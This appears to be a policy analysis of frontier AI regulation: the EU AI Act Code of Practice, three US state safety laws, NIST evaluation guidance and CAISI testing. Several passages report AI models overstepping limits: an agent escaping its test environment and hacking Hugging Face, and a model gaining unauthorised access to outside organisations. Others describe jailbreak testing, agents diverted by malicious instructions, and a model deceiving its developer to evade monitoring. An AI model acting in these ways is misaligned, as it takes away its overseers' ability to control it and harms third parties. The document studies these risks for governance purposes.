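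The other exception applies if the developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that offered unattractive terms could probably qualify for this exception easily, although it would have to justify itself to the AI Office.

The developer submits its evidence to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, the relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is close to a safety case, but the developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can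 give a developer acting in good faith another 15 business days if the developer supplies an interim version.

### What signing changes, and what the AI Office can enforce

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Unlike following a cited harmonised standard, signing creates no presumption of conformity, and the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

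The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, nor have the large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Any signatory can withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office updates the Code, each company decides whether to sign the new version. The Office therefore can't use the Code to impose stricter requirements on a company that objects, though it can still question that company closely under the Act.

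The Commission has been able to back those questions with penalties only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand documents, gain access to models for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). EU officials who find a developer's evidence inadequate can therefore act, although the model may already be in use by then.

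The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission had also confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

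Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches here. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and an agent that escapes from a test may well be running on such a model. The Code covers development before release, and both companies have signed it, but the fines are for breaking the Act rather than the Code.

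The AI Office is also short of staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes a new enforcement team of 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. If one competent evaluation takes 20 business days, a team of 38 can repeat only a few of the tests reported to it.

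### Three state laws built on one template

The first American law of this kind was the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits that Illinois requires. The heaviest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

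The RAISE Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate, is a good example of these laws. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A large developer must publish a framework that describes "in detail" how it handles ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from using its models internally.

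By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may lawfully report that they weren't involved at all, unless it committed to involving them in its framework. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why. It also sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

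California likewise requires developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely tracks the other two but adds the audits and stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers. New York adds a register, in which large developers must file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts before they may operate in the state. The statement doesn't cover safety, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

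### Whether a state official can reject the evidence

None of the three laws lets an official reject a developer's evidence simply because it is too weak. Suppose a company's framework treats a model as dangerous only if nine out of ten novices can make a virus with its help. An official in New York may think this threshold is far too high but can't order the company to lower it. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

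The ban on misleading statements comes closest to setting a standard of evidence. If a company announces after ten trials that its model poses no catastrophic risk, the attorney general could argue that the statement misleads the public, and a court would have to consider how much evidence a reasonable developer would want. But the Act excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and a company can protect itself by claiming less.

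New York nearly had a stronger rule. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have judged the release itself. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reports that the final version weakened the requirements after pressure from the technology industry. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's. This was a political change, made before the law took effect, and there is no sign that new findings about AI prompted it.

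The office that administers the RAISE Act can write rules to implement it and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could plausibly make developers disclose how many trials they ran, but the Act does not mention any power to decide how many trials are enough.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year "to audit their compliance", according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins also calls it a compliance audit, though DLA Piper's description, "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models", suggests something more ambitious. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without attesting that any model is safe. If the framework promises a biology test before each release, the auditor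 checks that the company ran the test and acted on the result. This doesn't establish whether the test could have detected a dangerous model.

The Illinois audits provide process evidence, but they are still an improvement. In California, if a company quietly skips a test, the attorney general may never find out unless an employee reports it. Cooley (2026) reasonably describes the Illinois law as moving from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Audits may also expose vague promises, since it is hard to verify that a company tested "appropriately".

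### Evidence after something goes wrong

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but not to keep any particular evidence about them. The laws also don't specify what investigation should follow. In New York, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. To work out why an agent broke out of a test, an investigator would want the agent's full logs, its instructions, the exact version of the model, and the network records. A company could file an accurate report on time and still lose all of these to routine deletion. The RAISE Act requires developers to keep material for five years, but only what they redact from published documents.

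The EU Code is better on this point. It calls for an account of the chain of events and a root-cause analysis covering the model's inputs, its outputs and any safeguards that failed. Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years.

The state definitions of an incident are also narrow. Under the RAISE Act, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, that counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The hack of Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. By contrast, the EU Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

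### Would fixed tests be better?

Defenders of this design make a strong case that fixed tests would soon be obsolete. Models improve faster than legislatures can amend laws, and developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on a test known in advance. The Code therefore requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that this requirement is a powerful incentive for measurably safer practices. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter call it "the best framework of its kind in the world", while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

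Critics reply that a weak framework is easy to comply with. The state laws make this worse by penalising companies for breaking their own promises. One company might promise four weeks of outside testing before every release, while another promises to "consider" outside testing. If both release a model after two weeks of outside testing, only the first has broken the law. A cautious lawyer would advise that company to promise less. Publication gives companies a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks, but it is unclear how much any of them will care.

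The risk that tests will become obsolete is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to let companies decide how much risk is acceptable or who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. Whether it is acceptable to double a novice's chances of making a virus does not depend on which benchmark is current. A legislature could settle that question and leave the choice of tests to experts. The best reply is that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to enforce a numerical limit. That is a fair reason to be cautious about setting limits, but it does not justify leaving the burden of proof unassigned.

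The EU's version is stronger than the states' because the phrase "state of the art" gives the AI Office grounds to call a framework weak, but it also leaves much to the Office's discretion. A Commission that wanted to attract AI companies could accept thinner Model Reports under the same wording, and outsiders might not notice because companies publish only summaries. State officials have less room to do this because they judge so little of the evidence, but the states' attorneys general are elected and can decline to sue.

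### The federal attempt to override the states

The greatest political threat to the state laws is the federal government. In his executive order of December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", President Trump told agencies to contest any state law on AI that they see as an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". In 2026 the White House released a policy framework that called for federal law to pre-empt, or override, state laws, including those on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned in April that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

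An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and when LaRoche wrote in September 2026, all three laws were still on the books. The threat evidently did not deter Illinois, which enacted its law after both White House documents, with broad support from both parties. Some in Congress want stricter federal rules. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have a duty to have a framework at all.

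### The five questions for the Code and the state laws

1. **Who can change the bar?** Mostly the developer, which writes its own thresholds in both systems. The AI Office can revise the Code for companies willing to sign the new version, and decides how strictly to read "state of the art". State legislatures control what a framework must cover, and Congress could override them.
2. **By what act?** A developer issues a new version of its framework, and can leave the EU Code by withdrawing its signature. Changing the underlying duties takes an amendment to the AI Act or to a state law.
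3. **How fast?** A developer can rewrite its framework in days. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years. New York rewrote much of the RAISE Act within a year of first passing it.
4. **With what notice and reasons?** Signatories must record how and why they changed a framework and give the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it. In New York, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a lower bar after it has begun to apply.
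5. **Subject to what review?** The AI Office can evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines, and the Court of Justice can review its decisions. State attorneys general can take a developer to court for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check compliance every year.

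## NIST's voluntary guidance on testing AI systems

A company that has to write its own safety framework needs some idea of what good testing looks like. In the United States, the obvious source is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, so companies can legally ignore its AI guidance unless a body with rulemaking power has written that guidance into a rule.

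### How advice becomes a requirement

Buyers can make NIST's voluntary guidance binding through contracts. NIST's guide to protecting sensitive government information, SP 800-171, is not binding by itself, but a standard clause in Defense Department contracts requires contractors who handle such information to follow it. A government agency or a bank could buy AI on similar terms. NIST seems to expect something like this. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, says that good evaluation practices can inform procurement, and invites comments from procurement specialists.

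State laws can also give voluntary guidance legal weight. Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. California's SB 53 is looser and requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. In negligence cases, American courts generally let a plaintiff cite voluntary standards as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, although ignoring a standard doesn't prove negligence.

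The effect of a NIST revision depends on how these rules cite the document. A contract that names version 1.0 keeps the same requirements if NIST later rewrites the document. The Texas law follows the latest version, so NIST could change a legal defence in Texas without a vote there.

### What the AI Risk Management Framework asks for

Buyers and lawmakers are most likely to cite the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. According to the agency's page *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes itself as voluntary and suitable for any sector. It calls for AI systems that work dependably and safely, withstand attacks and failures, protect privacy and treat people fairly, including by controlling harmful bias. It also says organisations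 should be able to explain how a system works and answer for what it does.

The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The company in the European example, which sells software for ranking job applicants, would govern by giving named people responsibility for the software's risks. It would map by working out who will use the software and whom it could harm, such as qualified applicants whose CVs have an unusual format. It would measure by testing how often the software wrongly rejects those applicants. It would then manage by deciding what to do about the result, which could mean fixing the software, adding a human check or withdrawing the product.

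The framework does not specify how many wrongful rejections by the company would be too many. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist", and the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. One reason is that the framework covers many kinds of AI system, and no single error rate could suit both a spam filter and a tool for diagnosing cancer. NIST would also have little authority to choose a rate, because that requires judging how much harm is worth accepting, and Congress asked NIST to produce a resource rather than to set limits.

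Two companies can therefore both follow the framework even if one wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants and the other wrongly rejects 10%. A customer whose contract requires "compliance with the NIST framework" gets evidence that the supplier followed a process, but must add any limit on errors to the contract separately.

### One score with two meanings

NIST's more recent documents cover the quality of evidence in more detail. AI 800-2, the draft guide announced in January 2026, is about automated benchmarks, in which a computer gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. It offers advice on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledged that benchmarks can't meet every purpose of an evaluation. It took comments on the draft until 31 March.

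AI 800-3, from February 2026, covers the statistics of AI testing. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which accuracy it measures.

In an invented example, a model faces 200 questions. It always answers 120 correctly, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. If the questions are a fair sample, its accuracy is 70% under both definitions, but the uncertainty differs.

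For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the 40 questions on which the model is inconsistent. Write *n* for the number of questions, *k* for the number of attempts at each, *w* for the average variance between attempts at the same question (here 0.05), and *b* for the variance between questions (here 0.16). The standard error is √(*w*/*nk*) for benchmark accuracy and √((*b* + *w*/*k*)/*n*) for generalized accuracy, because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. The 95% intervals are about twice the standard error on each side:

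| Attempts per question | Accuracy on these 200 questions | Accuracy on similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% to 73.1% | 63.6% to 76.4% |
| 10 | 69.0% to 71.0% | 64.4% to 75.6% |

Running the test ten times makes the left-hand interval much narrower but barely changes the right-hand one. To halve the right-hand interval, the testers would need about four times as many questions. Suppose a buyer requires the whole interval to lie above 65%. With the same answers, the model passes if the requirement covers only these 200 questions but fails if it covers questions like them. A contract that specifies only "at least 65% accuracy" doesn't establish which questions count, and the seller will prefer to count only the 200.

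NIST found the same pattern in real data from 22 leading models, including results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √*n* gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

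The report also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It usually gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It can also reveal bad questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the AI models' answers.

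The better statistics in AI 800-3 make it harder to overclaim from a benchmark, but even the wider interval covers only questions like those in the test. Someone still has to argue that the test resembles the danger it is meant to measure.

### What an average leaves out

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In one of NIST's examples, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, results tended to be consistent across attempts at the same question, and the failures were concentrated in particular questions. On the arguments, the models were more likely to get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

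The difference matters more when AI systems act on their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy misses much of what makes a system reliable. An agent that always succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always fails at the rest has the same accuracy as one with a 70% chance of success at every task. If each attempts every task five times, the first succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, and the second on about 17%. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it could fail at any task.

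The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They measured consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as a reworded instruction, predictability (whether the agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail) and the severity of failures. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort measurements of reliability, because an agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

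The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the models are now at least a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed. Their argument about severity doesn't depend on that size. An agent that returns 1% of its results in the wrong format has the same accuracy as one that deletes a customer's database in 1% of its runs, but no sensible buyer would treat them alike. AI 800-2 mentions robustness and worst-case behaviour, so the disagreement is about emphasis. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement of testing, while the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

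### After release, made to measure, and out of sight

A benchmark run before release can't cover everything that users will do afterwards. In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, on the challenges of monitoring AI systems in use. A related NIST report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), followed in November. It describes a meeting in May where more than 400 people discussed how to handle attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The report lists monitoring and the collection of evidence among the areas for future work. That work is only planned so far, but it could help to fill the gap that the state laws leave on keeping evidence.

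NIST's most flexible document is AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment uses a series of "events" and "tools" to produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from ANSI, the body that coordinates American private standards, presents the framework as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". The comment period ended on 6 October.

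A hospital and a recruitment firm need different tests, so the guidance's flexibility is useful. But an organisation that designs its own assessment can leave out the tests it expects to fail. And if rival companies build different assessments, their customers can't compare the results.

NIST's newest test programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, takes the choice of questions away from the developer. It began in July 2026. Developers take part voluntarily, and their models are tested on "blind" data that the developers have never seen. The first three tasks use image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST (2026) explains in the programme's road map that keeping the data in a closed environment reduces the risk of contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets through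 a separate track, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The programme is a partial answer to the worry that fixed tests soon become obsolete. It doesn't yet test for dangerous abilities, and it has no pass mark. Secrecy also has a cost for anyone worried about political interference. If NIST replaced a hard set of questions with an easy one, developers and the public would have trouble noticing, unless NIST published enough about the old and new sets to compare them. (Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.)

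### The order to remove three subjects

The clearest political intervention in NIST's guidance came in July 2025, when the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

The Trump administration's main reason was free speech. The plan argues that because AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, government policy should not interfere with free expression, and the AI the government buys should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". It treats climate policy mainly as an obstacle to building data centres and power plants. These are arguments about values and priorities. The plan cites no new finding that AI systems had stopped spreading falsehoods or discriminating, so the order is political redefinition in the sense used here.

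The free-speech argument has some merit. If officials decide what counts as misinformation, and companies follow their guidance to win contracts, the government can influence lawful speech without passing a law. But the argument doesn't seem to apply to climate change, since measuring the electricity a model uses doesn't restrict what anyone says.

Critics object that companies will stop looking for harms that the framework no longer mentions. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a group of civil rights organisations, addressed AI 800-2 rather than the Action Plan, but it made the underlying point that evaluation standards "define what gets measured". Suppose the ranking software wrongly rejects 10 of 1,000 qualified applicants, and five of those 10 come from a minority that supplied only 100 of the applicants. The overall error rate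 is 1%, but the rate for the minority is 5%, and a test that doesn't separate the groups will miss the difference. Anti-discrimination law would still apply to the company, but it might not learn about the problem until someone sued.

The effect depends on how NIST carries out the order. If NIST deletes only the named terms, the framework could keep its general call for fairness, and the company would still have a reason to compare the groups. A broader revision could remove the call for fairness too.

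More than 16 months after the order, NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework. In March 2026 slides for its advisory committee, NIST listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among future resources to "advance Administration priorities in high-priority domains" (NIST, 2026). In August, it still described the revision as in progress on its website. Until the revision is published, contracts and laws that cite the framework refer to the 2023 text, including its passages on diversity and sustainability.

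The order mainly changes which harms the framework covers. It doesn't direct evaluators to accept smaller samples or ignore uncertainty, and NIST's later technical documents have moved towards stricter statistics. But the 2023 framework also recommends that a team diverse in background and expertise inform decisions about risk. Deleting that recommendation would change who judges the evidence about any harm.

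The Action Plan also gave NIST the new task of evaluating Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with the Communist Party's talking points, according to NIST's slides. Testing whether a model repeats a government's propaganda requires methods similar to those for testing whether it spreads misinformation. The administration evidently thinks NIST can measure such things, but disagrees with previous administrations about which ones are worth measuring.

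Politics can also affect which evidence the public sees. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises a WIRED investigation into a study that NIST completed but never published. Several people told WIRED that NIST withheld the findings to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former employee said that publishing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden, so the problem may not be limited to one party. The study reportedly found that some categories in NIST's framework were too vague to be useful, which ought to prompt a revision.

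A further order in autumn 2026 showed how quickly the White House can change NIST's language. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that on 29 September President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Legal definitions stayed the same. By the next day NIST had retitled its main AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Other agencies have been slower, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

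Technical work has continued under the new name. In November the agency released a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI improves what people can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory measured this kind of improvement, and its ambiguous result shows why guidance would be useful.

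### The five questions for NIST's guidance

1. **Who can change the bar?** NIST writes the text, and the White House and the Commerce Department can direct it. Congress ordered the original framework but left the contents to NIST. Buyers, states and courts decide whether the guidance has any force.
2. **By what act?** NIST publishes a new version. The White House needed only a policy plan to order the revision. No legislature votes, although a contract that names an old version keeps it.
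3. **How fast?** NIST retitled a web page within a day of an order. The original framework took 18 months to develop, and the revision has taken nearly as long without appearing.
4. **With what notice and reasons?** NIST usually publishes drafts and takes comments for about 60 days. It put the comments on the original framework online but didn't plan to do so for AI 800-2. The Action Plan gave political reasons for the deletions and cited no new evidence.
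5. **Subject to what review?** Very little. Courts rarely review guidance that binds nobody, and NIST's advisory committee can only advise. A court or agency that relies on the guidance can still decide how much weight to give it.

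## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security, in some cases before release. By early 2026 it had become the federal government's main tester of AI. That June, President Trump gave the leading role to a group of security and finance officials, and the White House has refused to publish the testing framework they produced.

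### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after an executive order on AI in October 2023. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute survived. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that May that an early draft of the announcement kept its responsibilities largely the same. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the unit in June, he dropped "safety" from the name altogether. (In autumn 2026, after the president's order on the term "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

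NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the unit's current mission, which includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The unit also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models, and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It is harder to determine what the unit lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as getting models to follow human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks.

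The word "demonstrable" could affect the burden of proof. If officials read it strictly, a danger doesn't count until someone has demonstrated it, so inconclusive evidence favours the developer. Testing American models is also in some tension with promoting them. In March 2026, NIST listed the adoption of AI throughout the economy, and of American AI abroad, among CAISI's focus areas.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models before and after release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. Chris Fall had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as CAISI's director. Burns left after four days, reportedly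 because officials pushed him out.

### What a CAISI evaluation can support

CAISI's best-known public work compares Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it published tests of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. The testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

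A company choosing an AI agent could reasonably prefer the American models on this evidence. Federal buyers may well do so, since CAISI has agreed to support testing for government procurement. But the comparison doesn't establish that the American models are safe. CAISI set no limit on how many malicious requests a model may answer, so there is no standard for judging the 8%. Refusal rates also mean less for a model that people can download, because they can retrain it to stop refusing. For such a model, evidence of what it can do without safeguards is more important.

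CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai, according to NIST. It has also published tests of American models. In 2024, under its old name, it released the results of joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic never guaranteed that the public would see the results.

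### Executive Order 14409

By May 2026 the White House was becoming more cautious about frontier models. Anthropic had at first given its Mythos model only to selected organisations to look for security flaws, and officials worried that such models could help attackers. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber ability and a voluntary framework for early access to models.

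Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the agencies choose a threshold of cyber ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on exceeds the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. A model that exceeds it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These might be banks or power companies that want to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The developer and the government choose the partners together.

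The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the government could have it for more than 30 days before the public does. In an earlier draft, the period was reportedly 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order requires the agencies to consult NIST but doesn't mention CAISI. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources, some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

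The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order leaves much to the agencies, including which cyber abilities count, which benchmarks measure them and where the thresholds lie. The NSA's threshold determines which models get a closer look, but the order doesn't specify what finding should stop a release, or whether inconclusive results after 30 days of testing should count for or against it. The order also covers only cyber ability, so a model could give serious help with a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold.

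Developers can decline the early-access review. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that they can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. That is true of any model the NSA can buy or download, but the NSA needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

### How long CAISI stopped publishing

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, and the *Journal* expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

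Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the pause. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and for publishing their security flaws. On 30 June his office was still urging the White House to let CAISI publish (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), so the pause had apparently lasted at least three weeks.

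The pause did not stop all publication permanently. NIST has posted material from CAISI on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, and GLM-5.3, released on 14 August. Officials may have lifted the pause once the agencies had finished the framework, or the pause may never have applied to Chinese models. An exemption would be more worrying, because the public would then see the government's evidence about foreign models but not about the American models that most Americans use.

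CAISI has since developed closer ties to the White House. An Associated Press report from November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP report relies on anonymous sources, and informal reporting doesn't prove that anyone has altered a test result. But informal reporting gives political staff an early view of results, and possibly a chance to object to them, without any public change to CAISI's mission.

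### Anthropic's withdrawn models

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released a public version of Mythos, with extra guardrails, earlier that week. Export controls limit which foreign countries and people may receive a technology. PBS reported that Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user. This may be because a company that sells access online can't reliably tell which users are foreign.

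The public knows little about the evidence. In the PBS interview *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* said officials feared users could word prompts to get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that few specifics had come out. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's motives are hard to guess because it is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds competing models. It is unclear how much its concerns influenced the decision.

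A working jailbreak is serious evidence against Fable 5, because Anthropic's safety claim for the model depends partly on a filter that redirects dangerous biology requests. But jailbreaks have worked on nearly every model. The American models in CAISI's 2025 tests answered 8% of malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, and the government left them on the market. Those models were much less capable than Fable 5, so there may be a good reason for treating them differently. But without a published limit, Anthropic's competitors couldn't tell whether their own models would have passed.

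Both models returned on 1 July, and it is unclear what changed. The reversal followed new evidence if Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and the government had tested them, but it was closer to political redefinition if the two sides had simply struck a deal. There were grounds to suspect a political motive, because the administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". But an administration that mainly wanted to punish Anthropic would probably have kept the models off the market for more than 19 days.

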